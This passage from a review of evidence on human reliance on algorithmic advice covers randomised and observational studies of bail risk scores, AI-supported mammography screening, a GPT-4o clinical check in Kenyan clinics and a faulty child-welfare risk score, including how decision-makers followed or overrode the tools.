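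Allocation removes the need to weigh advice on the cases the AI handles alone. Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews allow a rough estimate of the possible benefit. The AI was right about 24 of the 25 reviews on which it was most confident. If people had judged the other 25 without help, at their usual accuracy of 82%, about 89% of all the answers would have been correct. People who reviewed all 50 with the AI's answers and confidence had the same score, but they had to judge twice as many reviews. The estimate is probably slightly too high, since the reviews on which the AI was less confident may also have been harder for people.

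If nobody reviews the scans that the AI clears, the clinic has no chance of catching the AI's errors in them. Suppose the AI clears 500 scans as normal and is wrong about one. A radiologist who catches 60% of such errors and wrongly flags 5% of normal scans would call back about 25 healthy patients, or about 42 for each missed abnormality found. Leaving aside the radiologist's time, review is worthwhile if the clinic considers a missed abnormality 50 times as bad as a needless call-back, but not if it considers it only ten times as bad.

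Allocation also gives up knowledge that only the person has, such as the clinical history that helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study. A scan that an AI classifies as normal from the images alone might look suspicious to someone who knows that the patient has lost 10 kilograms since spring. Giving the AI the records could reduce this loss, but a radiologist who never opens the case cannot notice what the records omit.

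If the AI cleared the normal scans, radiologists would see mostly abnormal or ambiguous cases and lose the steady supply of normal ones against which they learned to recognise disease. Bainbridge warned about this kind of automation, which leaves people with whatever the designer could not automate. The clinic would still need radiologists who could tell normal scans from diseased ones if the AI failed or if a new scanner produced images it could not read. To limit any loss of skill, the clinic could send radiologists a random sample of the cleared scans without marking them as cleared. This would keep the radiologists in practice and let the clinic measure how often the AI was wrong.

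Few of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed tested a fixed division of labour. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in working clinics that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also expect the best arrangement to vary within a single hospital. A trauma centre might have the AI work first on overnight chest X-rays and the doctor work first when teaching trainees.

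## Randomised trials in working courts and clinics

A few research teams have randomised access to a machine's advice among real defendants and patients, whereas in most of the experiments described so far, nobody went to jail or missed treatment because a participant followed bad advice. The people deciding these real cases had a queue to work through and colleagues who might catch their mistakes or make the same ones, and the machine made errors at its natural rate.

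Researchers running trials on real cases cannot control the machine's errors, since they could hardly give real patients deliberately wrong advice. A trial therefore shows whether access to a particular machine helps on balance in a particular workplace, but it seldom shows how many of the machine's errors people caught or how many of its correct answers they rejected.

### The Dane County bail trial

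In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official called a commissioner sets the terms on which people arrested and held in jail can go free before trial. With a signature bond, the person promises to return to court and pays nothing up front. Cash bail requires a deposit first, and those who cannot pay it stay in jail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings of three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 people appearing in an afternoon. The commissioner read a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard briefly from a prosecutor and a public defender.

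The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on a person's age and nine facts that mostly concern their criminal history. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. It does not use race or sex. A second formula combines these results with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, and the commissioner may ignore the recommendation.

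A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the commissioner and both lawyers a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, so the method worked much like a coin toss. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. During those years the county also introduced text-message reminders of court dates and cut back on drug testing. These changes would have distorted a before-and-after comparison, but they affected both groups in the trial alike.

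### Counting mistakes that nobody sees

A commissioner can err by releasing someone on a signature bond who then commits a crime, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The county can see the first mistake in its arrest records, but nobody can see the second. This selective labels problem makes it as hard for researchers to evaluate judges as for judges to learn from their own decisions.

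Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how randomisation partly solves this problem. Imai and colleagues' published counts for 1,891 cases from the trial's first year illustrate the method.

| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Signature bond, new crime** | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| **Signature bond, no new crime** | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
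| **Cash bail** | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Because the case number was effectively random, the share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both columns, apart from chance. Each of these people either received a signature bond, and appears in the second row, or had to post cash bail needlessly, and is hidden somewhere in the third. If one group has more of them in the second row, it must have correspondingly fewer in the third:

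change in needless cash bail = −(change in signature bonds followed by no new crime)

With the printout, signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by no new crime rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail must have fallen by the same amount. In total, the commissioner's mistakes fell by about 1.7 points. Researchers can calculate this total without knowing how many people posted bail needlessly in either group.

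A change of this size could easily be due to chance. A standard 95% interval calculated from the raw counts runs from about 9 points fewer mistakes to about 6 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjust for differences between defendants, also found no significant improvement. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the raw-count interval includes gains that a court might well value. They present the results as an illustration of the method because the cases make up only about 40% of the trial.

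The method assumes that the printout affects a defendant's later behaviour only through the bail decision. Greiner and colleagues' account of the hearings gives some reason to doubt this. The commissioner usually mentioned the printout aloud with the defendant in the room. When he ordered supervision without saying how strict it should be, the supervising office used the level on the printout, or its own judgement if there was no printout. Closer supervision might have changed some people's behaviour whatever kind of bond they had.

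### What the score would have done alone

The formula alone did not set bail for any defendant in the trial. But staff calculated scores for everyone, so researchers can ask what would have happened if the county had followed the formula's recommendations. The answer depends only on the cases where the commissioner and the formula disagreed.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2025), a set of lecture slides on the same research, reports that the commissioner's decision matched the unseen recommendation in 70% of the 943 cases without the printout. The commissioner chose a signature bond in 195 cases where the formula recommended cash bail, and cash bail in 89 cases where it recommended a signature bond. Arrest records show how the 195 people behaved on a signature bond, but not how the 89 would have behaved on one.

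Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with the missing cases by calculating the best and worst possible results for the formula. In a simplified version, suppose all 89 people would have stayed out of trouble, which is the most favourable assumption for the formula. Following it would then have spared them all needless bail. But it would also have imposed needless bail on everyone among the 195 who committed no new crime, or about 137 people if 30% committed one, as did people on signature bonds generally. So even in the best case, following the formula would have led to nearly 50 more needless demands for cash bail than the commissioner made.

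In the full analysis too, following the formula alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail, with no clear reduction in the number of people who committed crimes on a signature bond. The commissioner's own decisions were clearly better if needless bail is considered at least 1.8 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly better at any ratio from 1:100 to 100:1. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3, an open language model now several generations old. It was also harsher than the commissioner, though it had only the formula's inputs.

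The county had adopted the formula partly out of concern about racial disparities. Giving the commissioner the printout did not significantly change his error rate for either white or non-white defendants. For non-white defendants, following the formula alone would have produced more mistakes overall and more needless cash bail than his unaided decisions, even though race is not an input. For white defendants, the same comparison of error rates was inconclusive. Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis instead found hints that the printout's effect differed by sex, making decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

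### The full results and the single commissioner

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the completed trial. The printout moved decisions towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when he did not. But 28% of defendants in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

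Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons but stress that neither is certain. The formula may have been poor at telling defendants apart in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail itself may also have made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave with one type of bond and not with another.

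The trial's most serious limit is that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the vast majority of the hearings. Thousands of cases can provide a precise estimate of the printout's effect on him but very little evidence of how it would affect other judges. A less experienced judge, or one more afraid of public criticism, might have followed the printout more often.

Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the score for missed court dates and the history behind it. He paid less attention to the final recommendation, which he doubted was based on evidence, and little to the violence flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues, however, measured his agreement with the recommendation, so their results are better evidence of how the printout affected Hanson than of how well he weighed advice he was trying to use.

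He also said that with experience he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he was right, the formula also had some influence on the comparison group, and the trial would understate its effect. Assigning some judges to use the formula and others to work without it would reduce this problem but require many judges.

Hanson called the formula "the best tool I have" and believed that it improved his decisions. He said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county planned to print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. This was more than seven months before the researchers published even interim results.

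### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, had a more encouraging result. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

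Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard breast cancer screening (HealthDay, 2026). Earlier results showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% while screening detected 29% more cancers (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm.

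A better test is whether screening misses fewer cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard screening, or roughly 82 women compared with 93.

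The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than standard screening, as it was designed to do. ecancer reports that the AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The two rates do differ by 12%, but the gap is about 11 women in more than 100,000 and could easily be chance.

The evidence that radiologists using AI caught a larger share of cancers is stronger. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 73.8% in the standard group, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The published figures for detected and interval cancers imply about 80% in the AI group, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, but it should have fallen in the AI group if the AI had merely made radiologists quicker to call women back.

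The researchers could measure missed cancers because these eventually cause symptoms or show up at a later examination, whichever group the woman was in. It is harder to identify women who received treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them because, as with needless cash bail in Dane County, no one can see what would have happened otherwise.

### An automatic check in Kenyan clinics

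Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of training and a one-year internship, often without a senior colleague to consult. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said the child "would have just gone home" on any other day, and she credits an AI tool that checks her work with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

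The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record each time the clinician finishes an important part of it, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the check found no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes every decision.

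*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In an earlier version, clinicians had to request feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the standard for those.

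Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics, comparing clinicians with and without an AI advice tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. But the reviewers saw only the clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the research team worked for Penda or OpenAI.

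A later trial tested whether the tool benefited patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

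Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for instance, had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other.

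Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from any tool, because most patients recover anyway and clinicians' decisions are only one influence on whether they do. A modest benefit remains possible. An expert panel that reviewed 2,000 records found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the group with the tool, as Korom and colleagues had. The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, since both found better records but no clear benefit to patients.

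### How clinicians responded to the alerts

The Kenyan trial is also a rare study of reliance in everyday work. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice to be at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. It was neutral about the rest. By comparison, about half of the recommendations were wrong in the vignette experiment with nurses and physicians described earlier.

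Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. They therefore did not fully follow at least 723 of the 918 good recommendations. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Under-reliance seems to have been a much bigger problem than over-reliance in this setting.

The panel may have been too strict. A clinician who skipped a recommended test might have known the patient could not afford it, and written records often omit such reasons. When advice was mostly but not entirely appropriate, following part of it may also have been the best choice. Still, if clinicians did not follow much of the good advice, this may help explain why the tool improved records without clearly improving patients' health.

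### Why assistance helped in some trials and not others

Each trial compared a whole package with ordinary practice, so none can show which part of the package mattered. The way the AI fitted into people's work may explain the Swedish and Kenyan results. The Swedish AI sorted cases, and the Kenyan one interrupted only when it detected a problem, whereas Dane County's formula gave advice on every case in the group that received it, usually before the commissioner had decided.

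Sorting is attractive because it works without radiologists having to judge the AI's advice. If the AI wrongly gives a mammogram a low score, one radiologist still reads it instead of two. However, the Swedish AI also marked suspicious findings, which is advice that radiologists do have to judge. They may have found the extra cancers because of the marks, because they looked harder at mammograms with high scores, or both. Separating these effects would have required one group with sorting alone and another with marks alone.

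Dane County's data provide limited evidence about giving advice selectively. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated which defendants' recommendations the commissioner should see to minimise his mistakes. They found that he should see them only for defendants with fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new crime, plus the violence flag. This policy would have reduced his error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing him the recommendation.

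The Swedish trial cannot show how much a second human reader contributes, since both groups had second readers for at least some mammograms. It does show that a clinic that adds the AI can drop the second reader for low-risk mammograms without missing meaningfully more cancers. The Kenyan clinicians had no second human reader. They wrote down a decision before the AI checked it, just as participants in one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs committed to an answer first. Hanson usually read the printout together with the charges. This difference in timing might matter a great deal, but none of the trials varied it.

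Penda's experience suggests that automatic alerts reach clinicians better than advice they have to request, but nobody randomly assigned clinicians to one version or the other. Early in Korom and colleagues' study, 45% of visits with the tool produced an initial red alert, so the benefit cannot have come from interrupting clinicians only in exceptional cases.

By the end of that study, the share had fallen to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that immediate feedback taught clinicians to avoid mistakes. It may also have taught them what to type to avoid an alert, since the feedback was only the AI's opinion and didn't tell them how the patient fared. If clinicians did learn from the tool, some officers in the later trial's comparison group may have benefited too, because Penda had been using versions of it since February 2024. That would make the tool look less useful than it was,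 as Hanson's guesses may have done for the formula.

Staff coaching is another possible explanation. The tool's effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. But clinicians were also gaining experience by then, and Penda had been adjusting the software during the earlier period. The later trial added no incentives or enforcement, and clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. Coaching might have raised that figure, but testing this would require a trial that coached some clinicians and not others.

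The results may depend as much on the machines themselves as on how people used them. The Dane County formula relied heavily on criminal records that the commissioner could look up himself, so it may have given him little new information. The same may be true of the advice given to Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists. The decisions also differed in how much they could achieve. Doctors can treat a cancer that screening detects early, but if bail changes the behaviour of only one defendant in 20, even perfect advice about bail could have prevented very few crimes.

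## Observation of systems in everyday use

The Dane County trial covered thousands of bail decisions but mostly measured the habits of one commissioner. Court and agency records, by contrast, can cover hundreds of decision-makers over several years, long enough for the novelty of a new tool to wear off.

Records seldom provide a randomly chosen comparison group. A court usually introduces a risk score for everyone at once, often as part of a wider reform, so other changes may explain what happens next. Researchers therefore look for similar cases that the tool did not affect and calculate a difference in differences:

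effect = (change in cases with the tool) − (change in comparable cases without it)

Suppose that when scores are introduced, the release rate rises from 30% to 50% among defendants who receive one and from 20% to 25% among those who don't. The estimated effect of the scores is 15 percentage points. This is right only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the scores. If police stopped arresting people for minor offences in the same month, the mix of defendants would change and the estimate could be badly wrong.

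A second method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and below a cut-off. For example, a court might recommend release for scores up to 13 but not for 14. Defendants with those two scores should be much alike, so a sudden change in decisions between them probably comes from the recommendation. The method shows little about defendants far from the cut-off, whose cases may be easier to decide.

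### Advice that gave judges no new information

Since 1976, Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants' risk before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. By 2011, judges setting bail could see whether the formula rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk for missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate, but the risk calculation stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

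Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions without money bail rose by about 50% of their earlier level, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group. But the law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had previously ignored. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), expresses the problem as

estimated effect = effect of the recommendation + (1 − w) × effect of learning the rating

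where *w* is the share of cases in which judges were already using the rating. To estimate *w*, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. Judges turned out to have used the rating in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the rest, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

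Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Better information can hardly explain that rise. Albright's explanation resembles the one McLaughlin and Spiess proposed, in which a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant reoffends. The records fit this account but do not show judges' motives. A judge who wasn't worried about blame but felt obliged to respect the legislature's stated preference would have behaved the same way.

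Recommendations may matter just as much outside the courts. Albright cites research by Hausman on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose release rate fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release people. But the agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### How the same score can lead to unequal decisions

Kentucky's recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In the 2024 draft's analysis of about 142,000 cases, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received similar treatment. Afterwards, white defendants in these risk groups were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

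Black defendants had higher scores on average, so some gap would have appeared even if judges had followed every recommendation. Albright calculates that this gap would have been 3.3 points across all defendants. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the unequal effect came from differences between judges, who work in counties with very different populations. This can happen even when no judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

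| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in lenient decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 900 | 100 | 20 points |
| **Judge B** | 500 | 500 | 5 points |
| **Average rise for white defendants** | | | 14.6 points |
| **Average rise for Black defendants** | | | 7.5 points |

A racial difference can arise even if two judges each respond identically to defendants of both races, because most of the Black defendants may appear before the judge who changed less. In the Kentucky data, allowing each judge a separate response to the law shrank the racial difference by 75%, and what remained could have been chance. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher had a response about 4 points smaller. Megan Stevenson, who studied the same reform in 2018, also traced its effect on racial disparities to differences between courts.

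Detecting this disparity requires comparing judges across the state, because auditing only the formula, or each judge separately, would not reveal it. It is less clear why the judges responded differently. Albright suggests that a recommendation may offer judges less political protection in racially mixed counties, but those judges might also differ in experience or face more competitive elections.

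The size of the shift also shows how much discretion judges kept. Before the law, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. If the recommendation caused all of the later change, judges still required money from about half or more of the defendants for whom the state recommended no money bail.

### Overrides that served another purpose

Virginia judges used their discretion partly to protect young people. In July 2002 the state began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences, hoping to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The formula combined age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record to predict a new felony conviction within three years. If the score fell below a cut-off, the judge saw a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges could ignore the box and impose the ordinary sentence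 without penalty, because that sentence still complied with the state's sentencing guidelines.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the risk assessment's recommendations for diversion influenced sentences. People who scored just below the cut-off for a recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations.

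Incarceration of eligible offenders did not fall overall. If judges became more lenient towards people whose box was ticked, they must have become harsher towards the others, although the state had designed the tool only to reduce sentences. This shift towards jailing higher-risk people also did not reliably reduce crime. The rate of new felony convictions within three years was, if anything, about one percentage point higher.

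Stevenson and Doleac considered whether the formula was too weak. Future crime was very hard to predict, and even their own improved model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Both the formula and their model could still sort many defendants by risk, though perhaps no better than the judges already could.

Age provides a fuller explanation. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous adult incarcerations. But many judges regard youth as a reason for leniency because they consider immature people less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had complied fully, the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by about 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4 percentage points.

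A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still consider prison unjust, so not all of these overrides should be counted as under-reliance. The definition of calibrated reliance assumes that people agree on what makes advice right, but at sentencing they often disagree. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether the judges' discretion improved matters therefore depends on how one weighs those two results.

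Racial disparities did not detectably change across the state, although the data cannot rule out a 12% relative increase in sentence length for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

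A separate tool for people convicted of sexual offences could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet after its introduction the incarceration rate for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency easier to defend. That would explain the fall, since judges could cite the absence of a warning in the defendant's favour. As in Kentucky, the tool seems to have changed who could be blamed for a decision as well as what the judge knew.

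The Virginia records also show the danger of studying only cases in which people used a tool. About 30% of apparently eligible offenders had no score. Some were probably ineligible for reasons the data didn't show, but officials also skipped the form more often when a prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence. Comparing scored and unscored defendants would therefore mix the effect of the tool with that of plea bargaining. Stevenson and Doleac avoided this by including everyone who appeared eligible, with or without a score.

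### Whose overrides beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether a judge who overrides an algorithm predicts behaviour better than the algorithm does, which the evidence above does not show. They used bail decisions that judges in one American city made from October 2016 onwards.

One difficulty for the researchers was that a judge may override a recommendation because he or she generally prefers to release more or fewer people. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strictness could not explain a difference in results. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 210 of them miss court or commit a new offence. If releasing the 700 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 175 such failures, the judge's overrides made the choice of whom to release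 worse.

The other is the selective labels problem. Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so no one could observe how they would have behaved if released. But cases reached judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The behaviour of people released by lenient judges is therefore evidence about similar people whom stricter judges detained.

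In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

This seems to contradict the Dane County trial, where the commissioner did at least as well as the formula. But much of that formula's disadvantage came from its strictness, and Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before making their comparisons. The commissioner might also have been one of the skilful minority if he had worked in the city they studied.

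Their test also treats avoiding misconduct as the purpose of bail, so releasing a high-risk teenager out of mercy counts against the judge. The law supports this standard better for bail than for sentencing, because bail exists mainly to get people back to court and protect the public. But Stevenson and Doleac expect judges' reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too.

To let only the best 10% of judges override machine advice, a court would first have to identify them, which takes many cases for each judge. A judge who looked skilful by luck would do worse in later years. Even so, the finding makes average results less useful as a guide to policy, because the same rule allowing overrides can improve decisions in one courtroom and worsen them in another.

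### Overrides that change with time

An individual judge's reliance on an algorithm can also change over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before competitive partisan elections. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

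A trial run in the months before an election could have overestimated how much these judges relied on the advice in ordinary times. A trial that ended too early could have underestimated it. Stevenson and Doleac report that judges in Virginia appeared to use the scores less as the years passed, and they suspect that the judges did not find the scores useful. Or the judges may have learned which defendants tended to score low and no longer needed the form, as the Dane County commissioner said he had.

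Judges may not be relying on advice even when their decisions match it. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to deal with competing institutional pressures. If a judge decides to detain someone and then cites a high score to justify it, the record looks the same as if the score had changed the judge's mind. Interviews can help distinguish these cases, although judges may not recall or admit whether they made the decision before considering the score.

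A fall in overrides might likewise mean that the tool has improved, that its users have stopped checking, or that the mix of cases has become easier. To tell whether anything was wrong, managers who see overrides fall from 20% to 5% would need to know how often those overrides had been right.

### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

Very occasionally, a fault in a working system shows users wrong advice about real people, which an experimenter could not ethically do. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them risk scores from 1 to 20, calculated from records of earlier welfare contact, criminal justice involvement and behavioural health. If the score for the risk that a child would later be placed outside the home reached 18, the system labelled the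 case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, as if parts of a family's history did not exist, so the system displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports between January 2015 and December 2017, including 19 months before the county introduced the tool.

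The workers did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports, probably because the county investigated as many as its staff could handle, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. The rise came in the first month and lasted through the study, without the decline seen in Virginia. The need for a supervisor's approval may have helped sustain the increase.

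The workers also resisted many of the wrong scores. They investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory but only 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. The contrast was sharper when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

The investigation results suggest that these choices were sensible. After visiting the families in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Workers were also about as likely to investigate a truly high-scoring case when the display understated its placement score by more than 12 points.

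The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues is some of the best evidence that human oversight can work outside a laboratory, but the workers in it were compensating for one kind of error, missing data. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the recalculated score as correct, though it was only what the model would have predicted from the right inputs. The study therefore does not show that the workers could recognise a bad prediction made from good data, which is the more common worry with a working system.

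Recalculating a score later may also introduce hindsight. County records change as a case develops, for example when staff identify a different person as the alleged abuser. If an investigation produced information that raised the recalculated score, the workers would appear to have recognised a risk that nobody could have seen at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the database fault did.

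Workers corrected scores that were too low more consistently than scores that were too high. When a displayed score was too high, they responded clearly only in the top range. They may have had better evidence of missed danger than of false alarms, or they may have feared leaving a child in danger more than sending an investigator needlessly. In the second case, some of their apparent skill at catching errors would be a preference for caution.

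De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research which found that when officials in Maryland miscalculated recommended sentences for violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. This suggests that the judges' own views on punishment affected which advice they followed.

### What made the corrections possible

Besides the score, the hotline workers had the caller's account of what was happening to the child and direct access to the county's records. When the database fault removed a family's history from the calculation, the worker could still see that history on another screen. The worker and the machine were therefore unlikely to make the same mistake. If the county's records had been wrong, both might have missed the danger.

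The workers could have done all this without knowing that the software was faulty. Someone who judged the report mainly on the call and the family's history would often have reached the right decision whatever the score. The workers did shift towards high-scoring cases overall, so they did not ignore the tool altogether, but they seem to have treated it as one piece of evidence among several. That approach protected families from the fault, but it also meant that workers sometimes departed from a correct score.

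The display gave a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, because a worker could have noticed that a known earlier investigation was missing. But workers who saw the list might also have decided that they did not need to open the original records. The experiments on explanations described earlier make this a serious possibility.

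Workers also need time to check the score, since reading hundreds of items of family history takes far longer than reading a number. If calls doubled and staffing did not, workers would have to skip some of that reading, and the score would become the easiest basis for a decision. Workers would still decide every case under the same rules, but their check could become little more than approval of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research linking time pressure to over-reliance, though they did not measure how Allegheny's workers behaved on busier days.

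Staff shortages can also make correct advice impractical. A worker may agree that a family is at high risk but know that investigators visited last week, or that another child needs help sooner. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn against treating adherence as a measure of trust. The score estimated only some of the risks, and workers had to decide how to use a limited number of investigations.

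The study also excluded reports that Pennsylvania law required workers to investigate, including allegations of bodily injury and sexual abuse. These reports made up about 19% of those with a displayed score. The findings therefore apply to cases in which workers had discretion, often because the allegation was less specific or less severe.

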